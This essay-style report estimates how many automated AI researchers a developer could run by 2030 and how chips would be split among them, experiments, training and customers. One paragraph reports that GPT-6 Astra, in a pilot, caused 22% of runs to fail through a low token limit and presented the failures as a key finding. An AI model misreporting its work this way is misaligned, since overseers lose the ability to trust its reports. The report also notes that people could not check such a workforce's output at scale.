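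Economists get a similar cap by treating labour and computing power as inputs that can only partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case in which they are as hard to substitute in AI research as labour and capital are in American manufacturing. If the two inputs are also weighted equally, even unlimited labour would make software progress only about 6 times as fast as today. That figure falls inside the interviewees' range, but manufacturing data is weak evidence about AI research.

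### Whether the copies would be good enough

So far each copy has counted as a skilled researcher. If the copies are less skilled, adding more of them may not help at all. It is hard to believe that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, but Tadepalli points out that the standard economic model of research implies they could.

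In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Improvements in efficiency act like population growth among the automated researchers, while improvements in capability widen the range of tasks they can do. Because the tasks depend on each other, people become the bottleneck however many copies there are:

largest possible increase in research output = (1 ÷ share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

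σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited copies would raise research output at most about 6-fold. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold. In simulations based on recent trends, AI progress became self-accelerating on a fixed stock of chips in 49% of cases. This self-acceleration required both kinds of improvement to be fast enough.

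Today's models do not yet meet the standard of a skilled employee, at least at Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November test of six models on the organisation's own work. Even the two models that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, fell short of that standard.

An earlier round in October gives a better idea of where models fall short. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because an employee would have had to revise the same work.

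The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

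A more direct test of AI research supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on agents that were given the central question of an unpublished research paper, with that paper's authors grading the results like a conference submission. It concludes that open-ended research remains difficult for frontier agents, but calls the findings tentative and says a larger sample is planned.

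None of these tests can show what the models of 2030 will do. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. When the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, was released, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Four more years of progress at a similar pace could easily produce a system that meets Epoch AI's standard. But the tests do show that copies of today's models would not be researchers, no matter how many the chips could run.

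Flawed work can still be useful if a person corrects it, but people could not check all the work at the scale of these estimates. Suppose a person needs five minutes to check each task-hour of a copy's work. If all 10,000 of today's frontier researchers did nothing else, they could keep up with about 57,000 copies working at half human speed, less than 0.5% of the 12 million that the developer could run.

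## Whether the workforce would compete with training for chips

The 12 million copies in the central estimate would occupy 12 million H100e, a tenth of the leading developer's chips in 2030. The developer could use the same chips to test research ideas, train its next model or serve customers. How much it would give up by running automated researchers depends on whether the chips suit those other jobs and how many researchers it wants.

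### Which chips can do both jobs

Nvidia's and AMD's general-purpose AI chips and Google's TPUs can both train models and run them. Training a large model puts more strain on the links between chips than running one does, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging updates to the same weights. Chips in a small or badly connected data centre may therefore be able to run copies but not take part in a large training run. Clusters built for training can easily run copies.

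Developers can also move chips between jobs quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. The following week, the chips allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. All of this work was reinforcement learning, so the episode is better evidence that chips can move between models than that they can move between training and serving customers.

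Older chips lag further behind new ones at running agents than at arithmetic. By Epoch AI's index, a developer would need eight H200s to run as many agents as one GB300, but those eight could do as much arithmetic as 3.2 GB300s. It therefore makes more sense to run the agents on the newest chips and use the old ones for small experiments. Developers also want the newest chips for their largest training runs, so a workforce would probably compete more with training the next big model than with small experiments.

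Once installed, an inference-only chip doesn't take compute away from training. AI 2027 forecast that most of its automated researchers would run on such chips, and that they would use only 6% of the developer's compute. But the developer has to order these chips long before using them, and their memory and packaging could have gone into general-purpose chips, so the workforce competes with training when the developer places its orders.

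Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to separate from inference, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume that it achieves lower utilisation than the 15% to 35% they assume for ordinary training. A developer that plans to do a lot of reinforcement learning will already want chips with plenty of fast memory, which also suit automated researchers.

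Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that improves a model's performance for outside users from inference that is part of a training programme inside the laboratory. An automated researcher's work could also be of the second kind. If a grader can score a copy's finished work, the developer can train the next model on it, so the same hour of chip time yields both a research result and training data. Open-ended research is hard to grade, so it's unclear how much of the work could also be used for training.

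### The size at which competition starts

Matching the output of today's researchers would take almost none of the developer's chips. In the central estimate, 4,800 H100e, or 0.004% of the developer's 120 million, could complete 2,400 task-hours an hour, the same as the roughly 10,000 people who do frontier AI research.

For larger workforces, the number of chips is

H100e needed = task-hours per hour × FLOP per task-hour ÷ (3,600 × FLOP/s achieved per H100e)

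An H100e running at about 10% of its 8-bit peak achieves 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. GPT-5 used between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP per task-hour on the timed software tasks, which gives the first two columns of chips below. The last column uses the central estimate for research. Percentages are shares of 120 million H100e.

| Task-hours per hour | Software tasks, low | Software tasks, high | Research, central estimate |
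|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (today's researchers) | 33 | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| 1 million | 14,000 (0.01%) | 830,000 (0.7%) | 2 million (1.7%) |
| 100 million | 1.4 million (1.2%) | 83 million (69%) | 200 million (167%) |

At a million task-hours an hour, the workforce would hardly compete with training for chips in any column. At 100 million, the competition depends entirely on the compute per task-hour. If research took as little compute as the easiest software tasks, the workforce would use a very small share of the developer's chips, but on the central estimate it would need more chips than the developer had.

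There is no sharp line between the two situations, but a developer would surely notice losing 5% of its chips. In the central case, 5% is 6 million H100e, enough for 3 million task-hours an hour, or about 1,250 times the output of today's frontier researchers. With the low chip stock, the developer has 44 million H100e, and 5% of them is enough for 1.1 million task-hours an hour.

The faster a developer runs its copies, the sooner they would compete with training for chips. A million task-hours an hour would take 2 million H100e with copies at 0.5x human speed, but 29 million, nearly a quarter of the developer's chips, at 1.1x.

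### How developers divide their chips now

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of developers' chips count research, training and inference together. Using reported figures, Epoch AI also estimated that R&D and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. R&D took a larger share in 2024.

Anthropic seems to lean further towards R&D. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

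Only a small part of R&D spending goes on the final training run of a released model. Denain and Wu estimate 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs and waiting between runs, so the final run's share of the computation performed would be larger.

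An automated workforce would therefore compete for chips mostly with experiments. If the developer of 2030 spent half its compute on R&D and 10% to 23% of that on final training runs, that would leave about 46 to 54 million H100e for experiments and related work. The 12 million for researchers would be about a quarter of that.

Developers already run many agents for their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three sets of figures that the company wants to make public: how much of its R&D AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how it allocates compute. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

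If each H100e can run 0.4 to 2 copies of a frontier model, those agents would need 15,000 to 75,000 H100e. That is 1% to 6% of the chips Anthropic used in December 2025, and a smaller share of what it had by the following August. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

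Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for all AI R&D and about 12% of its compute for the R&D that AI itself drove. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, so both figures are conservative.

OpenAI measures its use of agents in dollars of inference, at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Willison (2026), reading the values off OpenAI's chart, put the median near zero in February and at about $150 in June. His best guess is that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

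A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that median and 90th percentile has a mean of about $3,800 per person per day. If the research organisation had 2,000 people working 250 days a year, their agents would use roughly $1.9 billion of inference a year. The headcount is an assumption, since OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the agents' share would be around 4%. Customer prices include a margin, so their share of the chips is probably lower.

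Both estimates come to a few per cent, close to the 6% in AI 2027, but the two companies' agents are hard to compare. OpenAI reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Anthropic's 30,000 agents, if they ran all day, would do 90,000 agent-workdays a day, about 17 for each of its 5,300 employees. Anthropic may run more agents, but a difference that large suggests that the companies count them differently, for example in how they treat an agent that is waiting for a result.

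### A rule for dividing the chips

A developer that wants the fastest progress should move chips between automated researchers, experiments and training until one more chip would add the same amount of progress in each. If a chip would add more by running researchers than by running experiments, the developer should move it to the researchers, and that advantage will shrink as the number of researchers grows.

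To apply the rule we need a formula for progress. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for output that depends on several inputs. Here R is the number of chips running researchers and E the number used for experiments and training together:

progress = R^a × E^b

Moving one chip from experiments and training to researchers raises progress by a fraction a/R and lowers it by a fraction b/E. Progress is greatest when the two are equal, which happens when R/E = a/b, so researchers should get a/(a + b) of the chips.

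Both exponents are little more than guesses. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that the company's Gemini programme might go about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, that gives b = 0.7. Forethought's interviews imply a value of a between 0.10 and 0.44 for total labour. If a is 0.25, researchers should get 0.25 ÷ 0.95 = 26% of the R&D chips. The ends of the range give 13% and 39%.

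If the developer kept half of its 120 million H100e for R&D, automated researchers would get about 16 million, or 13% of all its chips, and complete 8 million task-hours an hour. The same rule would divide the other 44 million between experiments and training. If 0.5 of the 0.7 belonged to experiments and 0.2 to the final training run, experiments would get 53% of the R&D chips and training 21%.

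Under the Cobb-Douglas function, the best share of chips for researchers stays at 26% even if each chip can run ten times as many of them. This is because extra labour in the formula can make up for a shortage of experiments without limit. If AI research needs experiments, more labour should eventually stop helping.

A second formula has that limit:

progress = 2 ÷ (1/l + 1/e)

Here l is research labour and e is the number of chips used for experiments and training, each as a multiple of its present level. With e fixed, even unlimited labour could only double progress from its level when l and e are equal. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration because nobody has measured it well for AI research.

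For the present levels, take OpenAI at the end of 2025, with about 870,000 H100e for R&D and the assumed 2,000 researchers, who complete about 480 task-hours an hour. At half a task-hour per chip, 960 H100e of copies would match them. Maximising progress then means choosing R and E to make 960/R + 870,000/E as small as possible, and the solution is

R/E = √(960 ÷ 870,000) ≈ 0.033

Automated researchers should get about 3.2% of the 60 million R&D chips, an eighth of the share they would get under a Cobb-Douglas production function. That is still 1.9 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete about 2,000 times as many task-hours as the 2,000 people.

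The table shows the progress that each way of dividing the R&D chips would achieve, as a percentage of the best possible under the same formula.

| Researchers' share of R&D chips | Cobb-Douglas | Poor substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31% | 51% |
| 1% | 54% | 95% |
| 3.2% | 72% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 99% | 85% |
| 26% | 100% | 78% |
| 50% | 89% | 53% |

A developer that didn't know which formula was more accurate could use 10% of its R&D chips to run automated researchers and achieve at least nine tenths of the best possible progress under either. The 12 million copies in the central estimate take 20% of the R&D chips, which is nearly ideal under Cobb-Douglas and somewhat wasteful if labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other.

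Diminishing returns to copies raise the best share in the second result. If effective labour grows only with the square root of task-hours, that share rises from 3.2% to about 20%. Each extra copy is worth less, but labour as a whole stays scarce for longer, so the developer needs many more copies before experiments become the main limit. The exponent of 0.25 in the Cobb-Douglas example already includes this effect, because the researchers Forethought interviewed gave answers for the work as a whole.

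### The argument for running no copies

Inference Magazine argued in early 2025 that a laboratory should not run automated researchers until their ideas were better than those of its best people. It reasoned that research is limited by compute for experiments, while ideas are plentiful. Researchers have long lists of things to try, and Sholto Douglas described the hard part as narrowing the list with imperfect information. A laboratory that runs automated researchers has to take chips from experiments, which leaves it too few to test the ideas they produce.

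The article drew the same conclusion for human hiring. If a laboratory adds a researcher, it has to divide its experiment compute among more people, which takes some away from those with better judgement. Models whose ideas are 90% as good as the best researchers' would therefore never be used. The article also argued that because chips cost billions and salaries far less, any sensible chief scientist will already have hired enough people to keep the chips in use.

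The usual reply is that a researcher's experiments use far more compute than the inference needed to run an automated researcher. In the OpenAI example, 870,000 H100e of R&D chips are shared among 2,000 people, or 435 each. Doubling OpenAI's research labour would take only 960 H100e, about 0.1% of its R&D chips, and by Douglas's figure, losing those chips would slow progress by less than 0.1%. The extra labour would be worth having if it sped up progress by more than that.

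The workforce could get more out of the same chips without supplying new ideas, because copies can find bugs before an experiment starts, watch it while it runs and analyse the results. Agents at OpenAI now do roughly this. The company reports that they write code, monitor runs and help to fix its research infrastructure, while high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what they write. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown.

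The reply works well for small workforces but less well for very large ones. If 12 million copies shared the other 48 million R&D chips, each would have four H100e for experiments and training, about a hundredth of what a researcher has in the OpenAI example. If the copies' judgement were no better than people's, they could not all do research the way people do today. Most would have to support a much smaller number of experiments, and at some point there would be nothing useful left to check or prepare.

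Inference Magazine acknowledged two ways its picture could be wrong. Inference could come to take very little compute, or automated researchers could become much better than people at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which would save the chips needed to run it. The figures above already strongly support the first possibility. The second matters more for the size of the workforce, because a copy that can reliably rule out bad experiments is worth running even when chips for experiments are very scarce.

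The article also made the sacrifice look larger than it is by guessing that laboratories use about 60% of their compute for customers, 20% for the largest training run, 10% for experiments and 10% for everything else. On that split, giving a tenth of all chips to automated researchers would take as many chips as the whole experiment budget. The figures for OpenAI suggest that the experiment budget is much larger.

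### What equal spending on training and inference would mean

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend about as much compute on training as on inference. It does not address whether training would limit the size of the automated workforce.

The argument works because a developer can often reach the same performance in two ways. It can train a model more and use less compute on each answer, or train it less and use more compute on each answer. Suppose that ten times more training compute allows ten times less inference compute. A developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could switch to 10 and 10, and serve its users equally well with 20 units instead of 101. Under this trade-off, total compute is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts.

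The balance moves if the exchange is uneven. When β factors of ten in training replace α factors of ten in inference,

training's share = α ÷ (α + β)

If a tenfold increase in training compute cut inference compute a hundredfold, training should get two thirds of the total. One side would need more than ten times as much compute as the other only if α and β differed by more than a factor of ten, and they differ by far less in the techniques that Epoch AI reviewed.

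The result shows how a developer can supply a given amount of work with the least compute. It takes the amount of work as fixed and leaves out experiments, so it doesn't determine how large the workforce should be or whether another hour of research is worth more than another experiment.

The balance between training and inference compute does affect what kind of model the workforce should use. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would occupy 29 million H100e for 100 days, or 2.9 billion chip-days. Running researchers on 12 million H100e for a year would take 4.4 billion chip-days, which is fairly close to the training total. But if another 60 million chips serve customers with the same model that year, inference rises to about 26 billion chip-days, nine times as much as training. By Epoch AI's rule, the developer should then triple the training compute to cut the inference compute to a third,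 which would reduce the total from 29 billion chip-days to about 17.5 billion.

A large workforce is therefore a reason to train more, because a model that needs less compute to run saves compute on every copy. But the larger run would need 87 million H100e for the same 100 days, well before those savings arrive. Epoch AI also cautions that developers can trade training compute for inference compute only over a limited range, and that they can't know demand in advance.

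In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI thinks that even if AI developers in general move compute from training to inference, this is unlikely to slow training much, because better models can do more valuable work for less. The same reasoning applies to automated researchers if their work is valuable enough to justify more chips.

### Customers who want the same chips

The chips that could run automated researchers could also earn money. One-year contracts to rent Nvidia's H100s cost 60% more than a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (October 2026). Chips normally lose value as better ones appear, so a rise that large is a sign of a severe shortage.

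Senior researchers face the shortage too. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known former researchers. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. If someone in his position can lose chips to another project, automated researchers will have to compete for them as well.

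In dollars, the workforce would still be cheap for what it does. At the estimated 2030 price of $8,800 per H100e, the 12 million H100e would cost about $106 billion, or $21 billion a year over five years before electricity. That is around $850 a year for each full-time-worker equivalent. The developer would give up more than this in revenue if customers would have paid well above cost for the same chips.

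This revenue belongs in the allocation rule because it pays for later chips. Inference Magazine describes serving customers as generating a surplus that R&D spends. A chip that serves customers this year adds nothing to this year's research, but its revenue may pay for more than one chip for next year's. A developer that has plenty of investment, or expects a lead in AI research to decide the competition, will care less about this revenue and give more chips to researchers, while one that has to fund itself from revenue will give fewer.

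The conflict is smaller when customer demand is low. Companies need enough chips for their busiest times, so some sit idle at other hours, and research agents can wait to use them. If customers used only two thirds of their 60 million H100e on average, the idle 20 million would be more than the whole workforce needs in the central estimate. The researchers would have to work mostly at night, and the developer could not use all the idle chips, because demand varies unpredictably and each pause means moving or rebuilding the copies' caches.
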